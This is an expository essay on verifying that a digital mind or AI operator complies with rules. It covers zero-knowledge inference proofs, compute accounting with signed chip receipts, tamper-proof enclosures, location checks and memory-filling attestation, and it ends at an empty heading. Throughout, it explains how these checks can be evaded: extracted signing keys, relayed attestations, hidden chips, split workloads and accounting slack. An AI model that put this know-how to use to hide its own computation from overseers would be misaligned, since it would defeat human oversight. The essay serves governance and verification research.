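# Binding compliance proofs to all the computation a digital mind performs

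## What a proof about one execution shows, and what it leaves out

A digital mind is a mind that runs as computation. The two standard examples are an emulation of a particular human brain and an AI system that has mental states, though whether any current AI system has them is disputed. A digital mind could be subject to rules, which might forbid it to run copies of other people without their consent or limit how fast it thinks. The simplest way to check that it complies is to read everything it computes, which comes close to reading its thoughts.

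In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A digital mind, or the company that runs its hardware, could use one to show that a run of a program obeyed a rule while keeping the run itself private. But the proof concerns only that run. It would be equally valid if the same mind had also run elsewhere, so it doesn't establish coverage, the property that the declared computation is all the computation there was.

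### The statement behind a proof

The party that must show compliance is the prover: the mind itself or whoever operates its hardware. The verifier checks the evidence and does not trust the prover. Both of them have a program C, an input x and an output y, and the prover's claim takes the form

I know w such that C(x, w) = y.

The witness, w, is the part the prover keeps private. Suppose C multiplies two whole numbers greater than one, and y is 8,633. The witness is then the pair 89 and 97, and a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that the prover has such a pair without revealing either number.

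Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness should always succeed. Soundness means that a prover without one should fail, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier should be able to produce, alone and without the witness, messages that look just like the prover's, so she learns nothing about w from the prover's messages. Completeness in this sense does not mean that the prover declared everything, so we need a separate term, coverage, for that.

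For a mind or an AI model, the claim must also be tied to a particular set of weights (the numbers that fix what a neural network does), because otherwise the witness could contain any weights. So the prover first publishes a commitment, a short value, often a hash, that fixes the data without revealing them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare it to a fingerprint, since the prover cannot later change the data but can open the commitment at chosen positions and prove that the values there match. The prover then claims to know weights W and a run t such that W matches the commitment c, t is a correct run of the model with weights W on input x, and t ends in output y.

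A compliance proof also shows that t satisfies rule R. Somebody has to write R as a program, which is difficult in itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), writing about AI treaties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verifier may robustly confirm a technical rule, such as a cap on the number of operations in a training run, and still need a separate analysis to learn whether the rule addresses the original worry. A rule against running copies of other people would be much harder to write as a program than a cap on operations.

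To let a verifier check a run of billions of steps without repeating it, the prover first rewrites the run as algebraic constraints over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, which the verifier can check with a technique called sumcheck. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g sums to v over all 2ⁿ settings of n binary variables. The verifier asks for the same sum with the first variable left open, which is a polynomial g₁ in one variable. She checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, then picks a random field element r and repeats the process with the first variable fixed at r. After n rounds, she only has to check a single value of g. A sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. To pass these checks with a false v, the prover must send a wrong polynomial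 at some point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier almost always catches the error by choosing r at random.

For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the prover instead shows that each input-output pair is in a table that both sides fixed beforehand. Many systems then replace the verifier's random choices with a hash function, which reduces the exchange to a file that anyone can check later.

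### FlashProve

Anthropic released a working system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the commercial problem that a customer who queries a hosted model cannot tell which model answered. A routing service may have swapped in a cheaper one, or an attacker may have tampered with the text.

Offline, the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment. This took about 39 minutes in the test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One commitment then serves about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). Online, the provider first answers the customer. Separate hardware then recomputes the answer from a full record of the request, logs the matrix products, roundings and non-linear steps, and turns them into a proof.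 The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). The proof covers the parts that ran and confirms that the model selected them correctly. It hides which parts they were, but not the architecture.

Most reports give the proving speed as about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) gives the fullest account of the technical report. Each request in the test filled a window of 1,024 tokens. One proof on its own took about 58 seconds, and a batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, which gives 110 tokens a second if every token in every window counts. But in the main test each proof covered only one output token, the one right after the prompt, and showed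 that it was the committed model's top choice. Checking every token of the reply took no measurably longer. Counting only those reply tokens, the rate was 39.1 a second.

A proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or about 21 seconds on a single thread, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

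The proofs took about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference for a batch of 24 requests, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was the same model running under vLLM, a standard serving program, on eight H100s. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes all the tokens in its prompt in parallel. Generating a reply one token at a time uses more GPU time per token, so the ratio would presumably be lower for a system that mostly generates.

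Seventy is small by the standards of this field. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions only one earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That proof was generated on a single DGX Spark, a much smaller machine, so part of the gap is due to hardware. It was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model more than three thousand times smaller than Maverick.

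Proving a learning step takes longer than proving an answer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, a light form of training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. The proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A digital mind, unlike a chatbot with fixed weights, would normally keep learning as it runs. Each change to its weights calls for a new commitment, and a proof that the new weights came from the old ones by permitted learning is of this slower kind.

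FlashProve's window is limited to 1,024 tokens. Its proof arrives after the answer, so a customer may act on a corrupted reply before learning that it was corrupt, and information leaked through the reply cannot be taken back. The team stated and proved the security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory has plans to deploy FlashProve.

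Engineering could remove all of these limits, but the important one would remain, which is that the proofs don't show what else a company computed. One proposed use of FlashProve is to help with policies that would require companies to use their hardware for inference and not for training stronger models. A regulator could ask for proofs of all the inference a company did in some period. 孙 notes that these proofs establish that the inference took place but cannot rule out that the company was training other models at the same time.

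Another proposed use shows why. Before releasing some code, a developer could prove that a given model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and had found none. "At least" is the natural form for a proof about executions, because each further proof adds to the total work that the prover has shown. Together, the proofs set a lower bound on what the prover computed. Showing that they cover all of its computation would require an upper bound, which no number of lower bounds can provide.

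### Why messages alone cannot establish coverage

The point is general and holds for every protocol, including those nobody has invented yet.

1. Take any prover who passes the verifier's test, running on a machine M. Let T be everything the verifier receives, with the time at which each message arrives. T is a random quantity, since both sides may make random choices.

2. Add a second machine, N, in another building. N runs any program at all. It sends nothing to M or to the verifier, and neither of them sends anything to it.

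3. Nothing that M depends on has changed, so M behaves as before. T therefore has the same distribution with N present as with N absent.

4. Let D be any test that takes T and either raises an alarm or does not. The probability that D raises an alarm depends only on the distribution of T, so it is the same in both cases.

If a test based on messages alone flags a second machine 99 times in 100, it also flags 99 in 100 provers who have no second machine, so the verifier can do no better than guess.

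The argument does not depend on assumptions about cryptography or computing power, so it holds even if the verifier has unlimited time or the protocol is longer. Giving up zero knowledge would not close the gap in coverage either. If the prover handed over the weights and a complete log of every operation on M, the log would still cover only M.

Even an honest mind's word cannot establish that it runs nowhere else, because it can report only what it knows. Someone may have copied it while it was switched off, and then the instance on M will sincerely deny that any other exists. If it does know of a copy, its report is useful only to a verifier who already trusts it, and we began by assuming that she does not.

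The verifier could instead keep the prover busy by setting so much work, with such tight deadlines, that no capacity remains for anything else. This idea has led to real protocols. But it works only if she knows an upper limit on M's speed. She cannot learn that limit from M's messages, because a slow machine and a fast one that idles half the time can give identical answers. This approach also does not constrain N.

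A better objection is to step 2. If N runs the same mind, the mind must have been copied there from somewhere, so there was a link after all. That is true, and a guard who had watched M since the mind first ran on it could have seen the data leave. But that guard would be watching the machine and its cables, so the test on messages is still not enough on its own and needs this physical monitoring added to it.

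So coverage needs a premise about the physical world, and there are few kinds of such premises. The verifier may know which hardware exists, how much that hardware can do, or what can leave it.

The first two work together. Suppose the verifier knows that the prover has n chips and no others, and that each can do at most r operations a second. Over a period of s seconds the chips can do at most n × r × s operations. If the prover proves d operations of declared work, then

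undeclared computation ≤ n × r × s − d.

The proof supplies only d, the declared work, on the right-hand side. If the difference between capacity and declared work is near zero, the verifier has coverage. If the chips stood idle half the time, or their real top speed is uncertain by a factor of two, she has very little. Signed receipts from the chips are one way to make the declared work add up to capacity. But if n, the number of chips, omits even one that she doesn't know about, the bound fails and the error doesn't show up in the sum.

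A verifier who can account for all traffic leaving the hardware has grounds to think that no undeclared result got out, but she has not shown that no undeclared computation took place inside. Accounting for traffic may be enough when the worry is a weapon design or a stolen model, but it is not enough when the worry is what happens to a mind while it runs.

### Whose computation, and where

"All the computation" can mean several things, and a rule about a digital mind has to settle which.

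"All the computation" can mean everything one server computed in a given period, such as Monday to Friday, whoever wrote the program. This meaning is the easiest to work with because a verifier can put a seal on a server or stand next to it. It would suit a rule about how somebody uses a particular installation, but it doesn't cover copies of the mind on other machines.

"All the computation a digital mind performs" can also mean everything the mind computes, on any machine. A cap on thinking speed needs this meaning, and so does a limit on the number of copies, because a mind that thinks at the permitted rate on each of ten machines defeats the purpose of both. To enforce either limit, the verifier needs a way to recognise the mind wherever it runs. A cryptographic commitment gives her an exact fingerprint, but it is much too narrow a test. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint,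 although no one would say that this creates a different mind, and a mind that learns would stop matching its own fingerprint within a day. Even a verifier who could inspect every computer in the world could not rely on fingerprints to find the mind's other runs. She would have to judge how similar two programs must be to count as the same mind, and cryptography cannot help her with that judgement.

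In the widest sense, the computation a digital mind performs includes whatever anyone computes on its behalf. The mind could stay on its own machine and pay someone else to run a forbidden program. A rule against running copies of other people is surely meant to prevent this too. But the other machine need not hold any version of the mind, so finding the violation requires tracing requests and payments as well as hardware.

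Baker and colleagues face a similar problem for states and companies, and their way of dividing it applies fairly well here. The verifier's first task is to check declared uses of computing power, confirming that the models and outputs were produced as the developer reports and that the declared models and data have the required properties. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses. This requires accounting for all the work done at known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for a violation.

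Zero-knowledge proofs belong to the first task, confirming that an output was produced as declared, and FlashProve is a good tool for this. Accounting for known sites means covering each machine on the list. Covering a mind also requires accounting for hidden sites, because a copy can run on any hardware that can hold it. Covering delegated work requires all of this plus some knowledge of who acts for whom, which is outside the scheme.

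That study describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All six depend on hardware or people, as one would expect if messages alone are not enough. According to the study, determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably, while the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

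### What it would cost to prove a mind's thinking

If a mind runs for one hour on one GPU, proving the whole hour at FlashProve's overhead takes 70 to 95 GPU-hours. For the proofs to keep pace with the mind, its operator needs 70 to 95 GPUs for proving, in addition to each GPU running the mind.

The proving chips also compute, so the verifier has to account for them. About 99 percent of the hardware now only generates proofs about the other 1 percent, and she has to know that it does nothing else. If her estimate of the proving chips' capacity is off by 1.1 to 1.4 percent, the error amounts to one GPU-hour, which is as much thinking as the operator declared. A second layer of proofs, about the proving chips, would not help, because it would again show only that the chips did this work, not whether they did anything else. At the same overhead, it would also take some 5,000 to 9,000 more GPU-hours.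 A verifier who relies on capacity may be better off with fewer proofs, since she would have less hardware to watch.

The time needed to check proofs also adds up. At the measured rates, one GPU-hour of prefill corresponds to about 28,000 requests, whose proofs take up about 520 gigabytes and would take a single processor thread about 160 hours to check. Seventeen seconds is a short wait for a customer who doubts one reply, but the checking time becomes substantial over the whole life of a mind. A verifier allowed to see the weights could instead rerun the GPU-hour of prefill in about an hour.

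FlashProve's proving hardware recomputes the answer from the record before proving anything about it. If a mind's thinking consists in running a computation, then making the proof runs that thinking again, later and on other chips. Philosophers disagree about whether repeating the same computation amounts to a second experience. Whichever view is right, the proving chips are a place where the mind runs, so a rule about everything this mind computes anywhere has to include them.

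In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain takes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. An H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and newer chips are several times faster. One mind would therefore need about one H100 on Carlsmith's middle figure, and anywhere from 0.01 to 100 across his range.

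Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks, but copying a particular brain in detail may take far more. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a model of spiking neurons and about 10²² for one that includes their electrical behaviour. Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s.

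The spread matters because it determines which evidence carries over from AI agreements. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, and exclude smaller ones to avoid intruding on them. A detailed brain emulation would be of that size, so methods that could find an undeclared training run might find it too. A mind that fits on a single chip is at least a thousand times smaller. A treaty on frontier AI can overlook one server in a basement, but a rule about everything such a mind computes would have to cover that server.

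## Chips that sign a record of their own work

To compare declared work with the hardware's capacity, a verifier needs a trustworthy record of that work. One way to get it is to build the recording mechanism into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed proposal of this kind, FlexHEG, which is designed to let states check each other's AI development.

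A FlexHEG device holds an AI chip, its memory and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can observe the data and instructions that pass in and out, and it signs statements about them with a private key.

A signed record takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 main computing units. That adds about half a percent to the computation, whereas FlashProve multiplied it by 70 or more. But the verifier has to trust the hardware.

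### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A hardware root of trust is a component, usually holding a secret key, that must be trustworthy for all other checks on the machine to be reliable. An attestation is a statement about what the machine is running, signed by the root of trust. Attestation typically takes four steps.

1. The maker places a private key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and lists the matching public key in a table. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one takes the private key.

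2. When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a hash of the next program and then hands over to it. That program does the same for the one after it. The resulting chain of hashes is the measurement.

3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The root of trust signs this number together with the measurement, so the prover cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

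4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's table, checks that the random number is hers, and compares the measurement with the hash of software she has approved.

This covers only what the machine loaded at the start. The root of trust can also sign a session key, which then signs all code and data the machine loads later. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using this method to build records of AI training. Such software makes a false record harder to produce, but it doesn't stop the owner from running other software that records nothing. The verifier then has no attestation for that period and must be able to notice the gap.

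### Turning receipts into a negative claim

For each workload, the guarantee processor issues a signed receipt that records what data the chip processed and how. A single receipt, like a zero-knowledge proof, shows only that some work took place.

Petrie and colleagues get round this by adding up the receipts, a method they call compute accounting. Every receipt has to describe permitted work, and together the receipts have to account for the chips' full capacity. If both are true, the chips had no capacity left for anything forbidden. Someone who runs simulations unrelated to AI could combine a month of receipts into a single statement that their chips did no AI work that month, without revealing anything about the simulations.

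Suppose an operator has 100 chips, which gives 72,000 chip-hours over a 30-day period. Seventy digital minds run on one chip each the whole time, and their receipts total 50,400 chip-hours. Physics simulations take another 14,400. The guarantee processors attest that chips stood idle for 6,900 chip-hours. These add up to 71,700, so 300 chip-hours are missing. That is only 0.4 percent of capacity, but enough to run one more single-chip mind for twelve and a half days.

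The idle receipts matter a great deal here. Without them the gap would be 7,200 chip-hours, or ten chips for the whole month.

The receipts also must not overlap. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a device that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second device, which does 1,000 more and sends it back labelled 3,000. If the first device adds the two figures, it gets 5,000 when the true total is 3,000. This error hurts a developer under a cap on training, whose total looks too high, but it helps a dishonest operator in compute accounting, because work that never happened is recorded as using capacity. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device keep a separate count for every source and send the whole log with the data. For a million sources, the log takes roughly 30 megabytes.

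Adding up the computation recorded in receipts is easier than deciding whether it was permitted. A developer can split one regulated job into several that each look harmless. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and think that cloud providers could probably detect it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects to relying on totals at all, on the grounds that the number of operations in a training run, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about whether the work followed more specific rules. Enforcing a rule against running copies of other people would require receipts that identify what each program was.

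Inputs are also a problem, because data from outside may be the result of undeclared work elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the device could delay its use. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder two clusters from working on one job in parallel, but that it would take a delay of months to stop one long job from being continued as a series of short ones. A training set can be held back for months, but even a few seconds is too long for a digital mind in conversation. An auditor could instead vouch for everything the mind hears, but would learn a good deal about its life by doing so.

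### How much slack the sum leaves

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting without assuming special chips. A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what the chips did, and the verifier checks it, for instance by rerunning some of the workloads. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The rerunning must happen in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

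They also say that a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations may really use 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often discard intermediate values to save memory and compute them again later. In standard training, each parameter takes about two operations per token on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from six to eight, an increase of a third, so a 50% margin is generous if recomputation is the only cause.

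The figure assumes that the verifier calculates the number of operations from a description of the run, such as the size of the model and the amount of data. If she allows every developer a margin of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, one who recomputes nothing could use the whole margin for other computation. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain, that is about 160 years of thinking.

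A guarantee processor that counts operations as they happen would include repeated operations, which should remove most of this margin. How much it removes depends on how it counts. Petrie and Aarne mention using the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an estimate from its power use, which would be the roughest of the three.

Large training runs often reach only about 40 percent of a chip's theoretical peak, so even a perfect count of operations can make more than half the capacity look undeclared when compared with that peak. Counting in chip-hours, as in the example above, avoids this problem but assumes that a chip doing declared work is doing nothing else at the same time. That assumption is reasonable only if the guarantee processor monitors every instruction the chip receives.

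The other published figure, about 6 percent, comes from Dean and Larsen (2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that AI companies slow down by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. The company logs every workload with its user, chip type and time window, converts different chips to a common unit, estimates idle time and publishes the totals. An outside auditor then checks them, without any signatures from the chips. Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think additional auditing measures could achieve the 6 percent figure. On their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

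An error of 6 percent would be small enough for their purpose. In their example, the share of computing power that goes to capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and an error of six percentage points could not hide that drop. For the operator with 100 chips, 6 percent of capacity is 4,320 chip-hours, enough to run six undeclared minds all month.

### Keeping the key secret

The scheme depends on the private key staying inside the device. Anyone who extracts it can sign receipts for work that never took place. One extracted key is therefore enough to hide what one chip is really doing, because false receipts can account for all of that chip's time.

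FlexHEG relies on an enclosure with sensors that detect tampering. If they detect any, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key, and it can also be set to permanently disable the AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring a design that avoids the battery such sensors need. The device would derive its key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure would change the measurements and the key would be lost. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving a key this way may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

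Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on the market in April 2025 with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. But these devices are small security modules. An AI chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to release that heat through air, liquid or a conducting surface while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne conclude that national intelligence services can likely defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

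The chips in today's data centres have much weaker protection. Their security features centre on trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that shield a program from the machine's operator and can attest to the program's identity. In 2025, several academic teams with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that Nvidia does not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering either.

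How much a compromised signing key matters depends on how many chips a violation involves. To hide a large training run, a state would have to tamper with thousands of chips, and inspectors who examined a random sample for damage would have a good chance of finding some. Hiding a mind that fits on one chip would take only one compromised key, so sampling would be less likely to catch it. A verifier could look for assurance that doesn't depend on a secret key, such as filling a machine's memory so that nothing else fits.

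### Which machine answered

Even if the key stays secret, an attestation doesn't reveal where the machine is. The computer scientist Bryan Parno described this problem in the 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. A user checks whether the computer in front of her is running trustworthy software and receives a valid report. The report proves that some genuine chip is running trustworthy software, but that chip may be in a different computer. Parno named the problem after the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

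A signature is a number, so it is equally valid wherever someone made it. The verifier can tell which key produced it, but she needs separate evidence to connect that key with a particular box.

An inspector who walks through a hall with 100 servers and receives 100 valid reports knows that 100 genuine chips are running approved software, but she doesn't know that those chips are all in the hall. If five of them are elsewhere, five servers in the hall have reported nothing.

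One reply is physical, such as an inspector who matches each key to a case and seals it. Another is distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993 and which relies on the speed of light. If a reply arrives t seconds after the verifier sends her question, the device that answered is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Every microsecond the device spends thinking adds 150 metres to the bound, and a signature that takes a millisecond to compute would add 150 kilometres.

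Brands and Chaum kept the slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. The device first commits to a list of random bits. The verifier then sends one random bit at a time, and the device immediately returns that bit combined with the next one on its list. Afterwards the device opens the commitment and signs the whole exchange. To reply in time, a device that is too far away has to send each answer before the verifier's bit arrives, so it has to guess and is right half the time. The chance that it guesses every bit correctly over twenty rounds is about one in a million.

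A device can seem farther away than it is by delaying its answers, but it can't seem nearer. FlexHEG would use a looser version of this timing check over ordinary networks, with trusted servers as landmarks. Petrie and colleagues expect this to identify the country a chip is in but not much more, although a landmark close to the chip could locate it very precisely. The landmark would have to be inside a hall to determine which of the hall's servers are answering.

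Distance bounding locates a chip's key. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, so the check is only as reliable as the key's protection. It also gives no information about other hardware.

The ledger of chips also has to be complete. David Dalrymple first conceived of FlexHEG as chips that would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues abandoned this as infeasible, at least for early versions, because the enclosures will not be flawless and will need inspection, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. They also accept that some actors will always have computing power outside the system, and conclude that FlexHEG can govern only the most compute-intensive AI. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland,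 2026) makes a similar point about company disclosures, which is that the obvious way to break nearly any limit on AI development is to use unmonitored computing power. The verifier therefore has to find chips missing from the ledger by other means.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

A state that buys its verification chips from a rival has reason to worry about deliberate flaws, which can be very hard to find among a modern processor's billions of transistors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Those standards were published algorithms that anyone could study, and physical defences are harder to judge. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* starts with the problem of rival states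 and, as its title indicates, proposes designs that don't require chips both sides trust.

FlexHEG's first answer is to limit what both sides have to trust to the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The AI chip's design can remain one company's secret, since the guarantee processor treats the chip as a black box. The guarantee processor can be small, simple and open for anyone to inspect. The rivals could design it together and require a justification for every choice.

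If the blocs can't work together on a single guarantee processor, each could build its own to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply one of several nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the overhead from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

Both sides would watch the factories with cameras and resident staff, and would take perhaps one finished device in a thousand for detailed imaging and testing. If someone slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This is a useful deterrent for a treaty on large training runs, especially combined with the other checks, but a single altered device would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled.

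This system is planned but doesn't exist yet. Petrie and Aarne hoped to see it deployed at scale by 2027. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were still not ready to deploy.

### Who holds the keys

A device's signing key should never leave the device. But the verifier recognises genuine keys by looking them up in a table, which normally comes from the chip maker. The maker could list a key that belongs to no chip, and whoever held that key could sign false records. It could also remove a genuine key, leaving a mind that had broken no rule unable to prove it. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party that monitors the factories publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

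A second set of keys authorises updates to the guarantee processor's software. Whoever controls these keys decides what the processor records and whom it informs. In most of the designs, the processor can read the AI chip's memory, which contains a mind's thoughts if one is running there. A hostile update could therefore expose the thoughts that a zero-knowledge proof was meant to keep private. FlexHEG would accept an update only if k out of n parties had signed it.

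Whoever holds the third set of keys can issue licences, if the device requires them. Petrie and colleagues say that a general licence requirement is in effect a remote off-switch, and the only reliable kind, because an owner can block a signal to stop but can't forge a permission to continue. If a licence lapsed, an AI company would lose business, but a digital mind running on the chip would stop. The authority could cause this just by not renewing the licence.

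If this power is shared among n parties and a decision needs k signatures, any k parties can push a decision through and any n − k + 1 can block it. With seven parties and a threshold of five, changing the rules takes five parties, but three can stop the mind by refusing to renew its licence. Raising the threshold to six protects better against hostile updates but lets just two parties stop the mind. Updates and licences can have different thresholds, though. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that are valid with the signature of any one government from a list. With such a licence, all seven parties would have to refuse renewal to stop the mind.

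They also suggest a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would permit some computation whatever happened to the licence. For a digital mind, this could mean a right to keep running, perhaps slowly. But nobody could reliably repair a security flaw in the baseline, because users could decline the repair.

FlexHEG can be used only for verification, without licences. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no coercive power they don't already have. That is less reassuring for a digital mind whose host may run it only while its attestations are valid, because whoever controls the table of keys could have the mind switched off.

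The tamper response could destroy a mind even if every keyholder is honest. If the mind's only copy is in encrypted storage and a false alarm makes the device erase the key, the mind is lost. A backup on another machine would protect against this, but the mind could also run there, so the verifier would have to account for that machine too.

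## Filling a machine's memory so that nothing else can run

A program has to be stored somewhere before it can run. If a verifier knows how much memory a machine has, and can check that data she chose fills all of it, she knows the machine holds no other program. She doesn't need a secret key inside the chip to learn this.

Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, worked out the theory for ordinary computers that may contain malware. In their test, either the machine holds all and only the content that the verifier chose, or she discovers that it holds something else. They call the first outcome a software root of trust, because the verifier can build on that clean state. "Unconditionally" means that the result doesn't rely on secret keys or assume any limit on the attacker's computing power.

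### All and only

The test has four steps.

1. The verifier tells the machine to load a small test program and to fill the rest of its memory with content she has chosen. She doesn't trust it to obey.

2. She sends random numbers r₀ to rₖ₋₁ and x. She picks k large enough to fill the processor's registers, the few storage slots inside the processor itself.

3. The machine computes a single number from its entire memory and sends it back.

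4. She checks that the number is right and that it arrived on time.

The number is the value of a polynomial. If the memory holds the words v₀ to v_d, and p is a prime, the machine computes

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)xᵈ (mod p),

where sᵢ = r₀ + r₁(i + 1) + … + rₖ₋₁(i + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ (mod p). The symbol ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose the memory has just three words, 6, 12 and 9, and p is 31. The verifier sends r₀ = 2, r₁ = 3 and x = 10. The values of s are then 5, 8 and 11, and the coefficients are 3, 4 and 2. The sum is 3 + 40 + 200 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 31. If the second word were 13 instead of 12, the remainder would be 5.

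The machine evaluates the polynomial by Horner's rule. It starts with the last coefficient, multiplies by x, adds the next coefficient, and repeats. Gligor and Woo proved that this is the best possible method in a detailed model of a computer where every instruction takes one unit of time. It needs k + 22 words of working space and (6k − 4) × 6d units of time. With 16 registers (k = 16), that is 38 words of space and 552 units of time for each word of memory. An attacker who uses less space or less time gives the right answer with probability at most 3/p, which is about 1.4 in a billion on a 32-bit machine.

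The honest test program needs exactly this much space and time, and its answer depends on everything else in memory. An extra program must therefore displace something, and the machine then either gives a wrong answer or takes extra time to recover the missing words. Earlier timing tests allowed 0.2 to 2.6 percent slack, which Gligor and Woo say an attacker can easily exploit.

Other parts of a computer, such as network cards and disk controllers, have small processors and memories of their own. The verifier has to test all of them at once and set the length of each device's computation so that they finish almost together, because a free device could otherwise help one still under test. With up to 16 devices and 32-bit words, malware survives one round with a probability below one in eight million.

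On a small board with a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, the test takes about 700 seconds. An ordinary polynomial with fixed coefficients takes under 12 seconds on the same board, so computing the random coefficients takes up almost all of the 700 seconds.

### What the verifier must already know

The proof relies on knowledge of the hardware instead of trust in a key. The verifier needs correct specifications for every component, a source of true random numbers, and a direct connection to the machine. She must also be sure the machine gets no outside help while it computes. Gligor and Woo place her so close to the machine that any exchange with a distant helper would cause a delay she could detect.

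These assumptions are reasonable for someone testing her own laptop, because the attacker is remote and has changed only the software. Here, the prover owns the machine and may have changed the hardware too. If the machine has more memory than its specification lists, the extra memory can hold a program that the test doesn't reach. The verifier therefore has to inspect the machine first, because the mathematical argument relies on what she finds.

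Gligor and Woo also left graphics processors (GPUs) out of their count of devices, because malware in a GPU doesn't survive a loss of power. That makes sense if the worry is persistent infection. But a digital mind would probably run on a GPU, and its operator could reload the mind after every restart.

### Looking for a single instruction

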